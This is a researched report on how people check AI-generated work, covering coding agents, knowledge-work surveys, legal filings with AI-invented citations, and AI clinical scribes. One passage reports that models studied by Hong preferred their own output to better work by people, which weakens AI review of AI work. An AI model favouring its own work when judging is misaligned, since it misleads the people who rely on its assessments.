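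The average is different in public projects. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five of the agents it covers merged faster on average than human ones, though four of the five agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that the slower agents, Copilot and Claude, may get more complex tasks. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests tend either to merge at once or to get stuck in repeated rounds of review that fail. The many instant merges can make the average look good even when the difficult cases take up a lot of a reviewer's time.

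At He's company, people reviewed a smaller share of the finished code and automated reviewers took over much of the rest, so oversight did not simply move to results. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review and track the code that people no longer look at. Otherwise, what gets checked may depend on how much time the busiest reviewer has.

### Defects and finished software

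Defects at that company did not rise noticeably with less human review. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, the author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

This rules out a collapse in quality but not much else. Developers revert code only after someone notices a fault, and reverts don't capture outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. A stable revert rate also means more errors when output grows. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than new features. They could not tell whether these fixes repaired faults in the new code or old faults that AI may have made easy enough to be worth fixing.

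*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar ones that didn't. The adopters sped up at first, but the gain faded, while their code stayed more complex and kept setting off more warnings in automated quality checks. Complexity and warnings aren't defects, but complex code is harder to review and change, so some of the harm from a hasty approval may appear months later.

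Automated tests also seem to be stopping more code. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software automatically, analyzed 28 million runs, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Activity rose 59%, but the median team's throughput fell 7% on the main branch, the version of the code that teams usually release from. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A failed build is an error caught, so the lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean worse software for users, but it does mean more repairs for people or agents to make.

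The gains also shrink between writing code and releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before the tools spread so widely. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone made 180% more commits (small bundles of edits to a project), but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

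Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They model each stage as combining the previous stage's output with human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. Extra code is therefore a poor substitute for human effort at later stages, and even unlimited code would increase releases only to a limited extent. Their data don't show that review in particular is the limiting stage, and a release may now contain more than it used to. But although the number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none.

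### Time saved on whole tasks

Counts of code are a poor measure of how much time a developer saves after checking the AI's work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run two trials that come closer to measuring this. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers timed the whole task, including any time they spent correcting the AI's output.

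In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They did not notice the slowdown, and their estimates of AI's effect on their time were too favorable by about 40 percentage points on average. AI that produces code quickly can evidently still slow a skilled person down. In OpenAI's calculation for GDPval, GPT-4o would also have slowed skilled people down.

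METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers found it hard to report their time when they did something else while an agent worked. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the trial's estimate. *Assessing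 heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports the view that the missing tasks were among those where AI helps most.

Developers' own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the increase in the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times. Speed may rise more than value because people use AI for quick jobs that would not have been worth doing otherwise, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged the effect in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value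 of any group.

At He's company, adopting AI and continuing to use it raised a developer's output of pull requests by an estimated 46%. This is compatible with METR's smaller figures, because the company's data run to April 2026, with newer models, and because counting pull requests measures the author's output without subtracting the time a colleague spends on review.

### Who specifies, writes and reviews

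Agents now write most of the code in places like He's company, and people's work has shifted to specifying what the code should do and judging the result. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found early signs that this shift favors experienced developers. His 2025 study covered 86,665 Cursor users, according to a summary in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Developers accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate for each additional 6.6 years of work experience. With autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, less experienced developers accepted more. Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to plan before asking for code. Sarkar says the work may be moving from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents", according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity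 boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025).

A higher acceptance rate can have different causes. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, on Cursor's website, Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give clearer instructions and so get better code, or may be more confident in their ability to judge it. They could also be checking less. Designers accepted agents' code 14% more often than engineers did, though they are probably not better at specifying software. Sarkar's comparison of companies is somewhat reassuring. After the agent became Cursor's default, 24 organizations that already used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests, relative to 8 that didn't yet use it, with no significant change in reverts. This shows that the companies had no obvious loss of quality, but it doesn't show whether experienced developers reviewed the code well.

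Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions distinguishes knowledge of the task from years in the job. An accountant who tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task, even if they can't program. Each prompt from an expert led the agent to take about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice. About 15% of novices' sessions ended in "verified success", meaning that the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. The figure was 28% to 33% for users from intermediate to expert. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without having produced any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

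Most of the benefit therefore came from a working knowledge of the subject, and mastery added little more. Part of the gap may come from the way it was measured, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more knowledgeable.

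A background in programming mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. At He's company, managers produced about 86% more pull requests when they adopted AI, a larger increase than for any group of engineers. The gains did not differ significantly between junior and senior engineers. These comparisons cover people who already have the tools and a job, so they don't show whether companies will hire fewer juniors.

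These measures also focus on what people can produce, but the ability to produce work is easier to spread to more people than the ability to review it. If a lawyer's script passes its tests, it works on the tested cases, but the lawyer may be unable to tell what the tests left out. Earlier research on open-source projects found that AI increased the amount of code while maintenance fell to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

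## Office and analytical work

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but no such test exists for a market analysis or a briefing note. The reader has to compare the AI's draft with its sources, the underlying data or what they already know. Because few of these checks leave a record, much of the evidence comes from asking people what they do. They report more checking than appears in their conversations with AI tools.

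### What people say they do

In May 2025, Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public-service advertisements, surveyed 1,503 US adults. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer to an open-ended question about whether, why and how they check its results, 75% said they check at least sometimes. Only about 950 respondents used generative AI, so the 75% is best read as describing users rather than the whole public.

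The phrase "at least sometimes" covers very different checking habits. Only 13% said they always check, while 28% answered only "yes." 24% said they check rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing results with other sources, usually through a search engine.

Their reasons fit the idea that people check more when they bear the consequences of an error. Some check work that matters or that would embarrass them if it were wrong, and one wrote of being "responsible for the results". Many of those who don't check use AI only for entertainment, trust it, or feel that checking defeats the purpose of using it. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step". Others checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool.

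About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts something they know, which is a form of review by exception. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may skip the check when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at least weekly and collected 936 examples of work tasks they had used it for. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants said they spent less of their effort gathering information and more of it verifying information and fitting the AI's answers into their work.

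Nobody graded the 936 pieces of work, so the survey cannot distinguish people who trusted a good answer from people who trusted a bad one. The questions also had people think about critical thinking before describing their own, which may have made them remember more of it.

### What they do in the chat

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined what users typed in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges. An AI model labeled each conversation for 11 behaviors. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out missing context in 20.3%.

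The 8.7% and the survey's 75% could both be accurate, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people. For example, if three quarters of users checked facts in just under 12% of their conversations and the rest never did, users would check facts in about 8.7% of all conversations, assuming everyone had the same number. Most answers would still go unchecked in the chat.

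About one conversation in eight produced an artifact, which is Anthropic's term for a finished output such as a document, an app or code. In these conversations, people gave more instructions but questioned the result less.

| What the user did | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 64% | 49.3% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21% |
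| Questioned the reasoning | 13% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations with an artifact, a relative drop of about 40%. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. People may assume that polished work is finished, or facts may matter less in many of these conversations, such as those about an app's layout.

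Another possibility is that people check artifacts just as much, but outside the chat, where Anthropic can't see it. If a user runs the code, opens the cited report, shows the draft to a colleague or silently compares a figure with what they know, the conversation counts as unchecked. This matters most for artifacts, because people make documents and apps to use outside the chat. The 3.7-point gap is therefore good evidence that people check less in the conversation when they get a finished product, but much weaker evidence that they check less overall.

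Anthropic found that people questioned the AI's reasoning in 17.9% of conversations in which they refined an answer, compared with 3.2% of those in which they didn't. This doesn't show that refining makes people more critical, because longer conversations give them more opportunities to question the reasoning.

### What a check consists of

Interviews give some idea of what the chat data miss. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, used a Claude-based tool to interview 129 people who had signed up for the company's AI courses, and 94 finished the interview. In all, 51% described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, their own data or another person. They usually checked code by running tests, while for writing they relied more on their own knowledge and a colleague's careful reading. In ten accounts,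 people mentioned asking a second AI.

The 62 participants who named an obstacle to checking most often cited a lack of expertise in the subject. Anthropic had expected the most common obstacle to be a lack of time, which Lee's knowledge workers had mentioned as a barrier. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice about plants. Participants were more confident about knowing when to check (3.9 out of 5) than about judging whether an answer was correct (3.7) or complete (3.5). They were unpaid volunteers, and about two thirds used AI daily, so other users probably check less and may face different obstacles.

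Eighteen participants described an error they had missed, and half of them had changed how they work as a result. Some now make Claude quote its source before it gives a recommendation, and some approve each stage of a long task instead of reviewing only the end result. These changes make errors easier to find, which in Lijo's model improves the finished work.

When people describe how they check AI output, they may overstate their care. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, instead watched 16 academic researchers, mostly PhD students, use AI tools for half an hour on tasks from their own research. The participants thought aloud as they worked and did not know beforehand that the study was about verification. Most used GPT-4o, now an old model, so their tools made up references more often than current ones would.

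Researchers often began checking when a claim contradicted what they knew, a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, or a bold statement had no reference. They then left the chat, looked for the source in a search engine or library, and tried to find the relevant passage. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then got a match for "mind perception". Checks could also go wrong, as when another participant rejected a paper because a research tool had mislabeled it as a systematic review.

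The researchers knowingly skipped many checks. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them, including one who saw that a summary named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it made no difference. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other research. Waiting saves effort on material they never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that the later check may never happen, and that people keep reasoning from things they first took to be true. One participant confirmed one quotation and then accepted the next two without checking, although one correct quotation is little evidence that the others are correct.

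When participants summarized a paper they knew, they checked points that looked wrong, but they often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. They had more need to check the summaries of unfamiliar papers, but fewer errors would have stood out to them. Several researchers insisted on checking whether or not they knew the topic.

Some of the faults participants met were irrelevant content rather than false statements. The tools tended to open by paraphrasing the question, which made the whole answer seem relevant. One participant wanted papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. The answer mentioned storytelling in its first paragraph but then listed papers that were not about it. Checking that the papers existed would not have revealed this problem. The participant first suspected their own prompt and had to reread the whole conversation to find out what had gone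 wrong.

Sixteen people are too few to estimate how often any of this happens. Thinking aloud also reveals only the decisions that people put into words, so the researchers will have missed most quick decisions not to check. Anthropic's chat data, by contrast, miss checks that did take place.

### The consultants' experiment

Researchers can tell whether people check well enough only if they know the right answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that met this condition, with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. About half got a set of tasks that suited the model, and the rest got one that didn't.

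The work suited to GPT-4 consisted of 18 small tasks about launching a new shoe, from proposing ideas to writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the tasks than those without it, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

In the other task, a business case, the consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but the notes held details that changed how to read the numbers, so a careful reader who combined the two would reach a different conclusion than the spreadsheet alone suggested. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the same material and the instructions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that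 consultants would do it well and the model would not.

About 84% of the consultants working alone got the right answer, compared with about 70% of those using GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. Averaged over the two AI groups, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points, a net loss of more than one in five of the consultants who would otherwise have been right. The introduction to prompting did not help and may have made results worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

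The consultants could do the task, as the group without AI showed, so lack of expertise, the main obstacle in the Claude Academy interviews, doesn't explain this result. Checking GPT-4's answer properly meant going back to the interview notes and working through the case, which was most of the job. The answer also followed plausibly from real numbers and contained no invented fact to arouse suspicion.

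Using GPT-4 also raised graders' ratings of how well the recommendations were written and argued, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged them by their writing and argument would therefore have had trouble spotting the wrong ones.

The researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the 19-point difference doesn't estimate AI's general effect on office work. The result is also dated. GPT-4 is from early 2023, and a current model might well notice what the interview notes imply. The more lasting problem is that the two kinds of task looked alike to the consultants, who had no sign that the model that helped with the shoe launch would misread the spreadsheet.

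### What is wrong with the work of current models

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are more recent evidence of the faults a reviewer has to find. In the October 2026 round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when a task required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

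In November, Hong tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general capabilities. A buyer could not tell from that index which model leaves more to fix. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would, but not well enough to meet the standard for an employee. In the research work, the models mostly showed poor judgment. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

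Other evidence suggests that models make different kinds of errors as they improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from the messy records of long office projects, including emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Weaker models failed at basic execution, while stronger ones made other types of error. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, though Anthropic has since replaced it twice. Mollick, one of the researchers behind the consultants' experiment, wrote that Fable 5.2's weak points are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts).

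Omissions, unoriginal ideas and weak first attempts are harder to find than false statements. A reader who doubts a statement can look it up, even without knowing much about the subject. But an article can overlook its most important finding even if every sentence in it is true, and a reader has to know the data well to notice. The Claude Academy participants felt least able to judge completeness. Similarly, a reader has to know the earlier work to recognize an unoriginal idea, and has to see a better version to recognize that a first attempt is weak.

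Epoch's graders often had something better in mind, or in front of them, to compare with the AI's work. For example, Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graphic with too much information, and the problem is obvious next to the clean, simple chart made by one of Epoch's designers. The experts who graded OpenAI's GDPval tasks also had a human's version for comparison. An office that uses AI to avoid doing the work twice has only the AI's version, so its reviewers can't compare the two side by side.

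Lijo's formula gives a rough idea of the consequences. In the earlier example, where a missed error wasted 600 minutes and finding one took 5, the checking threshold was 0.85%. If finding a fault takes an hour instead, because the reviewer has to redo part of the analysis, the threshold rises to about 10%. Suppose a tool leaves such a fault in 5% of its drafts. Looking for it would take more time than it saved, so the reviewer would reasonably let all the faults through, losing an average of 30 minutes per draft. The hour is only an illustration, but the example shows how a reviewer could be right to check the figures in a report and never examine its reasoning.

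Handing the review to another AI would take less effort, as some of the Claude Academy participants had found. A second model can compare figures with a source or rerun a calculation. It may help less with judgment, since the models Hong studied also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference might well choose its own cluttered chart over the designer's clean one.

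## Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers still file citations to cases that AI tools invented, although they can check whether a cited case exists in about a minute. Court filings cite earlier decisions by volume and page, and anyone can look up a citation in a free database. Office workers often have no similarly quick way to tell whether an AI's draft is right. Lawyers also have a personal reason to check, because in US federal courts Rule 11 makes the person who signs a filing responsible for a reasonable inquiry into the law. The EU's duty of human oversight, by contrast, mostly requires that someone be able to intervene.

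### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which Judge P. Kevin Castel set out in detail who did what. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue his point, and it answered in general terms without citing any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", ChatGPT made them up.

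Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury and submitted it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not withdraw the filing. The court also could not find several of the cases, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca obtained more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed a set of decisions and excerpts that Schwartz had put together. ChatGPT had invented six of them. One of these, "Varghese", began as a claim over a man's death and turned into another man's complaint that an airline had refused to let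 him board. The lawyers admitted what had happened only on 25 May, after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions.

In June, Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had told the truth when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases.

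Schwartz checked at least one citation. He looked for "Varghese", could not find it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up", he testified. The failed search was evidence that the case did not exist, but he was so sure of the tool that he explained it away. Castel doubted that this confidence could have lasted as long as Schwartz claimed.

### What the case count leaves out

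Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented content. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on such content, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database includes cases that ended in only a warning, but omits fake citations that no court wrote about.

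Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 US cases listed on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. 587 would be about 0.6% of 100,000 such filings, but only about 0.006% of 10 million. Nobody knows how many fakes went unnoticed, either. The count can therefore rise because more people use AI, because they check less, or because judges and opponents look harder. For the same reason, the larger number of self-represented people doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers.

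The count has been falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. Some recent decisions will be added to the database late, but it would take many of them for the fourth quarter to match the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

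Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) are less confident that better models will solve the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, they gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up every citation. About 25% of the citations from early models were fake or had a name that didn't match the reference. The share fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from 2024 but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so Charlotin could still be right about 2026. Newer models also cited more cases per document and more obscure cases, which makes a filing slower to check even if each citation is more reliable.

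### When a firm has a checking procedure

LoDuca and Schwartz had never used ChatGPT for legal work before and had no procedure for checking it. *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 dispute over legal fees in Delaware, involved a lawyer who should have known better. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer, Richard Rollo, chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics.

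Rollo was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, and used it to help draft and shorten the arguments in a brief. He left a junior attorney and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. The cases were real, but the brief included some invented quotations and misdescribed what the courts had decided. After the other side noticed, Rollo wrote to the court and at first blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions.

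The court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm because of its policy and training. That gives firms a good reason to adopt policies but less reason to check whether anyone follows them.

A second review can also fail at a much larger firm. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge for a motion with invented citations. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that a secondary review had missed the errors. The firm's letter listed 42 errors, which opposing lawyers had caught, according to Futurium's *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*.

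### Whether a case exists and whether it supports the point

The cases Rollo cited existed, so somebody had to read them to find anything wrong. Hicks (2026), writing for the Free Law Project in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that the nonprofit's free citation lookup tool shows whether a case exists, but finding out whether it supports the argument takes "a careful read". According to Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real source that didn't support the point.

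Checking that a decision exists takes much less time than reading it to check that it is described correctly. Suppose a lawyer loses 20 hours to hearings, letters and lost work when an error reaches the court. A one-minute lookup then saves time on average if more than one citation in 1,200 is fake. About one in 15 of GPT-5.1's citations is fake, so skipping the lookup makes no sense. But if reading a decision takes half an hour, it saves time only when more than one citation in 40 misdescribes its source. A lawyer who thinks nobody will notice the error will expect to lose less than 20 hours and will read even less.

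Software can do some of this reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added AI-written summaries of cases, and had AI agents look for mistakes. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated content, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. With Claude Code running Opus 4.8, 76% of the flags were correct, but it found only 63% of the errors. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms.

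Some false alarms arise because no free US database is complete. Liu and colleagues examined 132 genuine citations that were missing from the database their agents used. Gemini 2.5 Flash had flagged 66% of them as fake, and GPT-5 had flagged 25%. Canada has a free database with generally complete coverage of recent decisions, and one tribunal there described checking a case as "a simple search".

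Demir tested what models do when the right source is missing. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (a court's rulings on a legal point) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir removed the correct holding and made "none of these" the right answer. Six general-purpose models, most small and inexpensive, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of the questions used to test combinations of models. Accepting its answer only when a second model agreed cut this to 9.4%, but a person would have had to review 12.7% of questions unnecessarily, up from 3%. This is a multiple-choice test, so the gain may differ on real briefs.

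### Specialist tools and the Schwarcz trial

Many lawyers use AI products that search legal databases before answering, which should make invented cases less likely. The most recent test that Hicks cites, by the legal AI company Harvey, examined whole briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Checking that each cited case exists would catch none of these errors, and only a lawyer who knows the case would notice a dropped argument.

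A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues found that specialist research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) and Demir both still cite it for an error rate. Companies had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free. The figure is a share of queries, so it isn't comparable with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of citations. The products have changed since the article, but they still produce errors that reach courts. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 US cases in which lawyers had used a product made for the profession.

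A tool that makes errors can still improve legal work. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial with 127 law students from Michigan and Minnesota. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), the students did six tasks that practicing lawyers had helped design, such as drafting a contract or a memo. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Both tools significantly improved quality, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025). *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

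In the later trial, students using Vincent produced about as much invented material as students without AI, while those using o1-preview produced somewhat more. This suggests that retrieving real sources helps, though the students, unlike practising lawyers, had no client deadlines and no colleagues they could leave the checking to.

### What courts have tried

Some courts want signers to vouch for their citations explicitly. A Florida rule requires filers to certify that the authorities exist and that they have cited them accurately, and Texas has proposed a similar rule that would also cover quotations and holdings. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court considered a certification rule for AI and declined to adopt one. Lawyers already certify their filings under Rule 11, and LoDuca didn't open the cases even though he signed under penalty of perjury. Requiring a specific statement about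 citations may do more for people representing themselves, who often don't know that AI can invent a case.

Other courts require filers to disclose that they used AI. Hicks reports that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work, so disclosure does little to help judges decide which filings to check.

Sanctions are the most visible response. Vaquill found payments of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 US cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. Several courts have said, as Castel did, that they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had been candid. Such leniency rewards lawyers for admitting errors quickly, but it does less to make them check before they file.

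There is little evidence that any of these rules prevents errors. Cases involving lawyers multiplied after the publicity about *Mata*, but AI use grew too, and there might have been even more cases without the sanctions. The decline in 2026 could reflect caution, but Charlotin attributes it to better technology. A better test would compare courts that adopted a certification or disclosure rule with similar courts that didn't. Automated checks have found errors in experiments, but they haven't yet been shown to reduce the number that reach judges.

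The rules do affect who has to check. If partners must vouch personally for every citation, they can't leave the reading to a junior, and AI saves them less time. If they don't read the cases, opponents, law clerks and judges have to. Opponents have a strong incentive to find fakes, and found them in *Mata*, in *Leiske* and in a Sullivan & Cromwell filing, but their clients may have to pay for the search. Courts sometimes shift that cost back to the side that filed the fakes. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

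Opponents are a weaker safeguard when they rely on AI themselves. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases*, reports that a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a dispute after finding that both had used AI. Judges are not always a dependable last check either. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the parties using AI in a Georgia case from May 2026. The state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order, sent the case back and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

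## Clinical notes and patient messages drafted by AI

A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note has an advantage over a lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief, because the clinician took part in the conversation the note describes and can often spot a false statement without looking anything up. But the clinician may have only memory of the visit to compare the draft with, and memory helps less in noticing what the draft leaves out.

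### How the drafts reach the clinician

An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. Unlike some other tools, it doesn't check the clinician's decisions. In the pilot that *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* describes, clinicians asked for consent, started recording in a phone app and stopped at the end of the visit. The draft was usually ready in less than a minute.

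*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains what happens in that minute. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and the software may also label who said what. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a note in the required format. Each stage uses only the output of the one before. If the software attributes a doctor's question to the patient, the note may list a symptom the patient never had. If the doctor sees a swollen ankle but doesn't mention it, it won't be in the transcript the model rewrites. The clinician then edits and signs the draft, and is responsible for what it contains.

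A patient writes through an online portal, a model drafts a reply, and the clinician can edit, send or ignore it. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the draft to a patient with knee and elbow pain had 103 words, and the physician sent a reply of 59 words. The draft already ended with a notice that a named person had "reviewed and edited" it.

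### A census of 565 notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026. Most were existing recordings or transcripts of simulated consultations, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

Claude Opus 5 searched each of the 565 resulting notes twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to examine. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately checked each of the 5,898 against the full transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided. This left 618 findings, which represented roughly 265 distinct errors because different searches often found the same one. The errors affected 177 notes, or 31.3%.

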